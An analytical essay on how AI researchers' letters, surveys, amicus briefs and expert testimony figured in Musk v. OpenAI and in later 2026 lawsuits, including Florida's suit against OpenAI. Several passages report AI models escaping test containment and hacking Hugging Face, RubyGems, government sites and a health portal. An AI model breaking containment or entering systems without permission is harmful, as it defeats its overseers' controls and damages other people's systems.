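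The best evidence on less famous signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

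Almost nobody signed with much hope of a pause. Few said they signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter, although the students don't give an exact count. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about.

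These signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. This is close to the political cover theory, except that the cover is for executives. Baeza-Yates disputed the text but signed because he expected the fame of the main signatories to give it public impact.

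Respondents all agreed on only one point, that AI companies were moving too fast. A regulator could therefore have taken the signatures as decent evidence that many specialists thought so, but as poor evidence that they favoured a six-month pause or feared extinction. Hardly any signatories expected a pause, so it would be unfair to say the letter failed by their standards because none followed.

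The study was coursework that nobody had peer-reviewed. About a quarter of the people the students contacted replied, and they may have been unusually eager to explain themselves, perhaps because they had doubts. The interviews took place weeks after the letter had made news worldwide and critics had attacked the pause as unrealistic. Some signatories may have realized only then that they had never really believed in a pause. The students also let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which guards against misquotation but gives interviewees a chance to make their reasons sound better.

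### What the wider field thinks

Scientists who sign open letters are self-selected, so surveys are a better guide to opinion in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. About 70 percent thought society should give safety research a higher priority.

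Only about 15 percent of the researchers who received the survey answered it. The exact figures also deserve little weight, because the question's wording affected the answers and most respondents probably had no settled estimate before someone asked. The survey does show that other researchers besides Hinton take the risk seriously, though his own figure of 10 to 20 percent is above the typical answer. It also shows that the field has no consensus that either side could cite to officials.

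Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn them.

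A scientist who thinks researchers should be concerned may not think they should testify or back a lawsuit. She might put the risk at 10 percent and still refuse to sign anything because, for example, she distrusts the organisers or thinks the remedy would make things worse.

### Why others oppose or stay away

LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the fear of an AI takeover was "complete B.S." because today's language models lack abilities that even a cat has, such as lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He expects engineers to build more capable systems that pursue goals people set, within limits people choose. Hinton, who supervised LeCun's postdoctoral research, summarises this as a belief that people will always stay in control, and considers it as extreme as being certain that AI will kill everyone.

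LeCun also has a political reason. He thinks that rules written out of fear would end the open release of AI models and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies. In 2023 he wrote that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open release. Ng agrees about open models and has long argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. He reasons that a medical device and a chatbot might run on the same model but carry different risks. Both men signed a statement in favour of openness that the Mozilla Foundation organised in October 2023.

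Li's objections are more about evidence and access. In a Financial Times essay before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, she argued that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction" and leave room for universities and open-source developers. She similarly thought SB 1047 would hurt researchers who depend on models that larger companies release. This claim is partly about her own working conditions as an academic, which she knows firsthand.

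Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, want more regulation of companies but reject the focus on extinction. The pause letter cited a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that they had written with two co-authors. In their response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), they argued that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and that it flatters the companies by making their products sound almost omnipotent.

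Many of the people who signed the letter had the same worries. Struckman and Kupiec's respondents talked about misinformation, lost jobs, the exploitation of poorer countries and the concentration of power, and Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" first. He and Bender agreed more about the problem than about whether to sign someone else's description of it, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a researcher is unconcerned about AI.

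### What prompts an intervention

Scientists rarely decide to intervene without prompting from other people or events. Hinton credits a Toronto colleague, Roger Grosse, with convincing him to go public. Fortune (2023) reported Hinton's claim that he received a request every two minutes after announcing his resignation.

Officials sometimes invite scientists to speak. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the September 2026 briefing and chose Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Sanders already thought Congress needed a serious discussion of AI, so Hinton can't be credited with persuading him to hold one. Hinton may have influenced the other senators in the room. He said afterwards that comparing AI rules to the government's safety checks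 on medicines had resonated with them, but speakers can't reliably judge their own effect on an audience.

Advocacy groups also write statements and then look for people to sign them. The Future of Life Institute drafted the pause letter and approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing it. Researchers asked to sign this way can usually only accept or refuse, which helps explain why Vardi signed despite lines he disagreed with.

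In October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI models and to record failures. Scientists drafted the letter themselves, according to one signatory, the University of Toronto professor David Lie, who told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that models breaking containment during tests had prompted it. That summer, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other companies had disclosed similar incidents.

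Incidents like these alarm officials as well as scientists. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international board with incident reporting about two weeks before the letter appeared. If Canada now pursues the idea, the letter may have helped but can't have been its source. Hinton told The Guardian in November 2026 that proper regulation might have to wait for a serious incident, according to TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off never developing it'*.

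### Accusations of self-interest

Ng made the best-known accusation in October 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. Hinton replied on X that he was evidence against this theory, since he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That is a fair answer for Hinton, but not for the company executives Ng had in mind, who stayed in their jobs and kept giving warnings.

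Hinton said in 2025 that he had joined Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to ensure that his son, who has learning difficulties, would always be secure. He gave away his Nobel money, part of it to fund a prize for young researchers. He has gained a great deal of attention, but he was already among the most famous people in his field.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record instead of his motives. In September 2026 he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He said nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

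Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he has an obvious interest in the answer, but he also has a point. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, and hospitals still need radiologists. He had also called the 10 to 20 percent figure "just gut" a year before Huang attacked it. But Huang's "all" is wrong, because Hinton spent decades insisting that neural networks would work when most of his field thought they wouldn't. A gut estimate can also justify precautions if the possible loss is large enough, provided nobody presents it as a measurement.

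One partial test of these accusations is whether a scientist held the view before standing to profit from it. Russell passes easily, because his 1995 textbook predates the Center for Human-Compatible AI and its grants by about two decades. Gebru's case is even stronger, because she criticised large language models while working at Google, which was building them. She lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over the 2021 paper. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation.

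LeCun and Ng do less well on this test, because both were working for large technology companies when they first dismissed fears of an AI takeover. But the test can't show that their jobs shaped their opinions. People who think AI is safe are more likely to build it, and people who think it is dangerous are more likely to apply for safety grants, so beliefs and interests would match even if nobody had changed their opinion for money.

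## The case study of Musk v. OpenAI

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, AI researchers tried press statements, an amicus brief and expert testimony within a year and a half. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave written reasons for most of her decisions in the case, so readers can compare what the researchers offered with what she relied on.

### What Musk asked for

Musk's lawyer said in court that Musk gave OpenAI about $45 million between its founding and 2018 (Fortune, 2025). Musk sued first in a California state court and then, on 5 August 2024, in federal court. He claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of his co-founders, had won his donations by promising a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit. He said they had then used the money to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner.

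In November 2024 Musk expanded the complaint to 26 claims, added his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff and asked for a preliminary injunction. While the case was open, he wanted the judge to stop:

- OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investors who might fund competitors such as xAI
- the two companies from sharing board members, or using sensitive information they had gained that way
- OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring its important assets
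- OpenAI from doing business with companies in which any defendant had a material financial interest

Only the third request was about the restructuring. The first would mainly have helped xAI raise money, so someone could easily support one of these requests and not the other.

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that he will probably win the case and will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favours him, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Courts in the western United States let a strong showing on one point make up for a weaker one on another, within limits. The plaintiff must at least have a fair chance of winning or raise questions serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

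### Encode's brief

Encode filed its brief on 27 December 2024, a day after OpenAI published its case for restructuring. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode told the court that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for it.

The brief is mostly about the public interest. Encode argued that the public has a stake in safe AI whether or not anyone accepts that AI could cause extinction, because people already face biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. It cited a 2023 Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

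Encode then compared the legal duties of the people running OpenAI before and after the change. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the stockholders' interests, and under Delaware's statute they don't owe a duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit. OpenAI had said its main duty was to humanity, and Encode argued that this duty would "evaporate".

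Encode gave two examples of what the public would lose. The first was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Encode asked how a company that owed its investors a return could legally keep that promise. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all the equity in the business if safety required it, which Altman had mentioned in a 2022 text message.

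Finally, Encode argued that control over such a technology is itself a charitable asset and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving it up. This argument is weaker than the comparison of duties, which a judge could check against the statute. It accepts OpenAI's own predictions about its technology, which are poor evidence of what an asset is worth.

### What Hinton and Russell actually did

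Hinton and Russell each gave a statement for the press release that Encode issued two days after the filing. Only a lawyer signed the brief, and neither scientist's statement mentioned Musk.

Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit. He said that "allowing it to tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. Russell said that the nonprofit's board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing".

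Both men therefore opposed the restructuring, as did Encode's brief. Their statements don't support Musk's antitrust claims, his request for damages or his own conduct as a competitor, so Gizmodo's headline was wrong on this point. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Encode and the 'godfather of AI' join Elon Musk's bid* (2025), is a little more accurate because it goes on to specify the bid to block the for-profit switch, but Hinton hadn't joined any effort of Musk's. The article also quotes an analyst, Holger Mueller, who said that with Hinton's support for Musk it was "not clear what the final outcome may be". Mueller gave no reason why a statement outside the court record should affect the outcome of the case.

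Hinton's statement is an argument about keeping promises that also contains no computer science, so anyone could have made it. Russell's statement draws more on his field because it depends on AI posing an existential risk. Sixteen months later, Gonzalez Rogers stopped him from telling a jury about that risk.

### The ruling of March 2025

At the hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said she set a high bar for the kind of injunction Musk wanted. A month later she refused all four requests and gave her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

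xAI relied on three news articles to support its request about investors. The judge called them "classic hearsay" and gave them little weight, although she acknowledged that a judge may consider hearsay at this stage. Altman had denied the allegation in a sworn declaration, and xAI couldn't produce an investor to contradict him. If Musk's lawyers had attached Hinton's press statement as evidence, the judge would probably have given it no more weight than the articles.

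The request about shared board members failed because the two people concerned had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised the claim. The request about self-dealing failed because California law allows only certain people, such as current members, directors and officers, to sue over it, and the plaintiffs didn't qualify.

The request to stop the restructuring came closest to succeeding. Musk had no signed agreement, so his lawyers used emails to argue that his donations had created a contract or a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use the money for a stated charitable purpose. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had also considered making it a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive"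 and called Musk's chance of winning on this claim a "toss-up", which wasn't enough for an injunction.

She agreed with Musk on the rest of the test, provided that a trust existed. Protecting the trust would then be in the public interest, and she saw nothing unfair in briefly keeping OpenAI's structure as it was. She also accepted that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit.

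Parts of this resemble what Encode and Hinton had said, but the order gives other sources for them. Gonzalez Rogers cited no amicus brief from the case, and the phrase "amicus curiae" appears only in a passage she quoted from a 1998 Supreme Court decision. She relied for the public interest on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which Musk had filed with his complaint and which state that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain. The point about public money resembles Hinton's remark about tax benefits and isn't in Encode's brief. But the order quotes the hearing transcript, in which Musk's lawyers raised the tax subsidy and the judge restated their argument in her own words. A reader who compared only Hinton's statement with the ruling could mistake the resemblance for influence.

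A more basic reason to doubt that the brief could have won Musk the injunction is that it addressed the public interest, on which the judge already largely agreed with Musk. The motion failed on the question of what a few men had promised one another by email between 2015 and 2017, and Encode, Hinton and Russell had no evidence about that.

Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial, in autumn 2025, on the charitable trust claim and perhaps the related contract claims. She cited "the public interest at stake" and the harm that an unlawful conversion could cause. She thought the whole case would probably not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

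Some people worried about AI safety took the order as a near-victory. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had gone out of her way to signal that the core claim could have merit, even though she was unsure whether Musk had standing (the legal right to bring it). A pseudonymous writer who isn't a lawyer disagreed in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, arguing that the judge was unsure whether a trust existed and that her remarks on the public interest depended on the answer. The order supports this reading, since she found in a footnote that Musk's standing was sufficient for the purposes of the motion. Her comment about public money is the hardest to reconcile with it, because she didn't explicitly make that comment depend on a trust.

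### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked in AI safety or policy. They accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an attached declaration and said the company's charter had been a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*.

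Markov told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. If so, he made his accusation against his own financial interest, which strengthens it as evidence. But by then he worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which might gain from an OpenAI defeat. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit wasn't "going anywhere" and that the company was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic and xAI.

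The judge refused the brief on 1 May. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) objected to its factual assertions and wrote that it did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. The second objection was probably decisive because of the timing. When a defendant asks for a claim to be dismissed at an early stage, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Extra facts can't help much with that decision, even if they come from people who saw the events.

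A commenter on the LessWrong version of the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v* argued that Encode had avoided the problem because it had no first-hand knowledge and offered only a perspective. A reply pointed out that Encode had quoted opinion polls, which are also factual claims, so the distinction is not clear-cut. The odd result is that the court accepted a brief from a group with no inside knowledge but not one from people who had worked at OpenAI.

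In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed several of Musk's claims, including false advertising and racketeering, and let others continue, including fraud, implied contract and breach of charitable trust. OpenAI had argued that the fraud claim came too late because Altman had emailed Musk in 2019 about its first for-profit company. She replied that the email did not concern the nonprofit itself and that the record before her was not enough to settle the question of the time limit, which decided the case a year later.

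OpenAI had already restructured by the time the trial began. Hinton and others had also written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with the company and did not object to its final plan. The pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell jurors that those negotiations had happened but not how they had ended.

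### The fight over Russell's evidence

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Local News Matters had reported that Musk was asking for as much as $134 billion. He also wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board. Russell was the only expert Musk called to address AI technology directly.

OpenAI had tried to exclude Russell altogether, arguing that his opinions were irrelevant because none concerned its own safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because she thought evidence about AI's power and risks could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also rejected the argument that such evidence was unfairly prejudicial to OpenAI, since Musk was running a for-profit AI company himself.

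The two sides disagreed about what Russell had said about the risk of extinction. At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put it at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which adds up to about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had not quantified the risk and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that it existed. This answer may have protected Russell from questions about his arithmetic, but it meant that no witness would defend the numbers, and the judge excluded the opinion that relied on them.

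Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in, calling extinction "a real risk" and Russell the world's foremost expert, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". She told Molo that many people probably wouldn't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity, but this one was about other claims.

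Molo unsuccessfully used Russell's standing in the field as a reason to admit the evidence. The judge accepted that AI carries risks, but she objected that a debate about extinction would distract jurors from Musk's legal claims. Even unanimous agreement among scientists would not have answered that objection.

Jurors still heard about the risk of extinction, because Musk had already told them that AI could "kill everyone" while explaining why he helped to found OpenAI. A party can describe the fear that motivated him without proving that it was justified, whereas an expert's opinion would have encouraged jurors to treat the danger as established. The jury therefore heard the most alarming claim from Musk, who had a competing company, rather than from the professor who had studied the subject for decades.

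### What Russell told the jury

Russell testified on 4 May. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he listed dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also discussed cyberattacks and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

Russell's remarks about competition were the most useful to Musk. Russell said that whichever company developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. He called the contest "winner take all" and said there was a tension between pursuing AGI and keeping it safe. eWeek compares this to a 2025 model by the research organisation RAND, in which each competitor has a reason to accelerate unless they can all coordinate.

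For Russell's testimony to help Musk, jurors also had to accept that OpenAI had made a binding promise to put its mission before profit, that its for-profit business had made it give in to the race, and that giving in had broken the promise. Russell could support only the general idea that the race makes caution harder. OpenAI's cross-examination showed that he was not assessing the company's structure or safety policies, according to PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, a repost of a TechCrunch report.

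Russell's account of the race could have helped OpenAI. If the fear of losing pushes every developer to hurry, it would push a nonprofit too, and OpenAI could argue that its corporate form made little difference. Musk's side could have answered with the charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival, because an organisation that can leave the race is most valuable when no other can. Encode had emphasised that promise in its brief. Russell could explain why the race is dangerous, but evidence on whether OpenAI had abandoned the promise had to come from other witnesses and the company's documents.

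Musk's own business made the argument harder to present. Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers, without the jury present, that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company in the same field. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had never formed another nonprofit to pursue artificial general intelligence. Musk answered that he had already created OpenAI and saw no reason to create another. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, considered this his best moment under cross-examination.

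Reports differ on whether Russell's fee was $5,000 an hour. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, which copies a live report from The Verge, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. Forty hours would cost $200,000 at $5,000 an hour and $160,000 at $4,000. Either sum gives jurors a reason for caution, but the money is a poor explanation for Russell's views, because he had warned about AI for decades and had publicly opposed the restructuring in December 2024.

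The Verge's reporter wrote that it wasn't clear how testimony about AI risks was relevant to the dispute. One reporter's reaction doesn't show what the jury thought, but OpenAI's lawyers had focused on the same weakness in the testimony.

### A verdict about dates

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could accept or reject its finding, and she adopted it.

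The time limits for suing were two or three years, depending on the claim. Musk had filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, so unless an exception applied, a claim was too late if he knew or should have known about it before August 2021 under a three-year limit, or before August 2022 under a two-year limit. Musk's lawyers had said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. OpenAI pointed to much earlier events, and jurors had to decide what he knew and when.

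Russell did not address that. Musk's lawyers offered public posts in which a former OpenAI executive had explained his resignation in May 2024. They argued that the posts helped to show Musk had no reason to discover the company's transformation sooner. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the posts before the trial, noting that by Musk's own account he had discovered the transformation and hired lawyers the year before they appeared.

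A claim filed too late fails even if everything in it is true, so jurors could have reached this verdict whether they believed all of Russell's testimony or ignored it. If they were equally likely to find the suit late in either case, the verdict is not evidence of whether they believed him.

The verdict might be weak evidence of whether jurors believed Russell, if those who feared an AI race were tempted to be lenient about the deadline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jurors who believed him had a 70 percent chance of finding the suit late and jurors who didn't had an 80 percent chance. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that they believed him should lower it to 47 percent after the verdict. The speed of the verdict adds little, since jurors can answer a question about dates quickly even after weeks of evidence on everything else.

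The verdict cleared OpenAI of liability on the claims at trial, but it did not establish that the company had kept its promises or that Russell was wrong about the race. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the finding on dates before Russell's evidence could matter again.

### How far the evidence of influence goes

The table applies the first three levels of evidence to the researchers' interventions.

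| Intervention | Did the judge notice it? | Did she cite it as a reason for a decision? | Did the side it favoured get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's and Russell's press statements | No evidence that she did | No | No, she refused the injunction |
| Encode's brief | Yes, she accepted it | Not in the injunction order | No, she refused the injunction |
| Former employees' brief | Yes, she refused to accept it | No | In part, since some of Musk's claims survived |
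| Russell's testimony | Yes, and the jury heard it | Only in deciding what to admit | No, Musk lost |

Hinton's statement, the intervention that made the headlines, doesn't reach even the first level for any decision in the case. Encode's brief, the employees' brief and Russell's testimony reach only the first level. The fact that some of Musk's claims survived doesn't place the employees' brief any higher, because the judge refused the brief in the same order.

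A win or a loss alone doesn't prove whether an intervention had an effect. Musk might have lost more badly without the researchers. If they had a hidden effect, it was most likely on the early trial, which Gonzalez Rogers offered partly because of the public interest, the subject of Encode's brief. But she had also accepted a brief from Delaware's attorney general, and Musk's lawyers had also argued that the public would be harmed. A comment at the February hearing about Encode's argument, or a draft of the order that drew on it, would make influence more plausible. The published order instead suggests that she relied on the certificates and the lawyers.

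Even if Encode helped bring the trial forward, the trial came too late to affect the restructuring. It began about six months after OpenAI completed the change, and it ended without a finding on whether the change broke a promise.

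## How other 2026 lawsuits use scientists' words

Musk's lawyers hired Russell to give evidence, but plaintiffs in four later lawsuits, filed between June and November 2026, relied mostly on what people had already said or written about AI for other purposes.

| Lawsuit | Main claim | Order requested | Main evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, 1 June | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | At first, to stop misleading users and collecting young children's data; from September, also to stop developing new models without independent safeguards | Harm to ChatGPT users, health research, OpenAI insiders, later hacking incidents |
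| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) against OpenAI, 29 September | Unfair competition, through breach of an anti-hacking law | To stop OpenAI and its AI agents from entering computer systems without permission | OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack |
| Four nonprofits against five AI developers, 12 November | Unfair competition, through danger to public health and interference with property | To stop the companies from developing or deploying new models | Incidents and the companies' own warnings |
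| California against OpenAI, 16 November | Public nuisance and deception | To change OpenAI's practices and take the profits from them | OpenAI's published reports |

All four cases were at an early stage in December 2026, and none had produced a known ruling on the order requested.

### What Florida took from OpenAI's scientists

When he announced the suit, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of ignoring internal and external safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The office's *Complaint* (2026) is far more specific about the internal warnings.

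Florida brought ten claims, four of them under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and permanent orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Its June list of requests does not mention the development of new models. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal children's privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), and Florida asked on 10 July for the case to be returned to state court. It had evidently returned by September, when Uthmeier filed his next motion in the state court in Highlands County.

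Several of the insiders Florida quotes are well-known AI researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, reportedly told a staff meeting that basically everyone at the company would soon have to switch to safety work. Dario Amodei, who later left to found Anthropic, complained while at OpenAI that everything was "a rotating set of schemes to raise money". Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, emailed the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". When he left in 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

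Florida uses these warnings mainly to prove that OpenAI knew about the dangers. In its gross negligence claim, the state alleges that the company consciously disregarded a serious risk, partly by ignoring precautions "voiced by OpenAI's own scientists". In its defective design claim, it uses the same warnings to argue that a safer product was feasible, since OpenAI could have done the testing its scientists recommended.

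Offering a statement to prove knowledge also avoids the hearsay rule. Even if a judge wouldn't accept Leike's email as proof that OpenAI was neglecting safety, Florida could offer it to prove that someone had warned the board, which doesn't depend on whether Leike was right.

By that logic, Hinton's warnings could be evidence too, since OpenAI can hardly deny having heard them. But they would mostly prove that OpenAI knew about a different danger. OpenAI could have heard that AI might wipe out humanity without knowing that ChatGPT might help a 16-year-old plan his suicide, which Florida says ChatGPT did in the case of Adam Raine.

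The insiders' evidence is much closer to that harm, and it concerns events that outside scientists had no direct knowledge of. Florida alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to beat Google by a day, and cut months of safety testing to one week. It quotes an employee who said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. It also alleges that OpenAI promised Leike's team 20 percent of its computing power and gave it 1 or 2 percent.

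Much of the material comes from one New Yorker article published in April 2026. A complaint can draw on journalism because it only has to set out what the plaintiff intends to prove. At trial, Florida would need the people themselves to testify, or their emails. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of news articles in Musk's case suggests that the article alone might be of little use as evidence.

Florida did not attach a sworn declaration from any scientist to its complaint. The closest thing is Sutskever's deposition, his sworn answers to lawyers in Musk's case, which Florida cites from a transcript on the forum LessWrong. Florida uses his description of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", which is testimony about a colleague's honesty and gains nothing from Sutskever's expertise in neural networks.

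Florida does rely on outside scientists, but most of them study people. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, presented chatbots with troubling proposals and found that 90 percent of the time they supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier. Other researchers found that people who used AI to identify an illness were wrong as often as people who didn't. These studies concern the harms that Florida says its residents suffered, though some are less specific than they look in the complaint. Clark tested several chatbots, so his 90 percent figure isn't specific to ChatGPT. In the MIT study, lonely people may have chosen to spend more time with ChatGPT.

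Florida's complaint does not mention Hinton, Bengio or Russell. It also omits the 2023 statement on extinction, even though Altman signed it and Florida was looking for proof that he knew the risks. Florida's lawyers used older remarks of his, including a 2015 interview in which he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cited *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from AI company employees. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed that letter, but the lawyers credited it only to "several former employees".

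### The motion to stop new models

On 28 September 2026 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wanted OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He also objected to the chatbot's use of first-person language and the ways it prolongs conversations.

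Much of the motion is about the summer's incidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Stan lists an attack on the software distribution service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. Florida also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. However, Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the incidents varied in severity and that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

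Florida then quoted AI insiders on where this could lead. The most prominent scientist it quoted was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board. When he joined, he said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which excerpts an Ars Technica report. Florida also cited OpenAI's essay "An Alien Mind" and the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,300 AI industry employees had signed.

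Christiano had for years worried publicly about losing control of AI, so the statement revealed little new about his opinions. It was useful to Florida because he made it in September as a director of OpenAI, which the state was suing. A month earlier, it would have been one more outside expert's warning. OpenAI could still answer that one director's opinion isn't the company's, especially if he gave it as a personal belief.

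The outsiders in the motion are harder to identify. Walker and Lotz reproduce a passage in which Florida says "researchers" wanted to test ChatGPT's guardrails and found, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails". In its June complaint, Florida had attributed those words to the chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose staff had posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, diets and self-harm. The test may have been sound, but the motion described the head of a campaign group as "researchers".

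Neither Walker and Lotz nor Slashdot mentions Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the 2023 statement on extinction, or a sworn declaration from Christiano or any other scientist.

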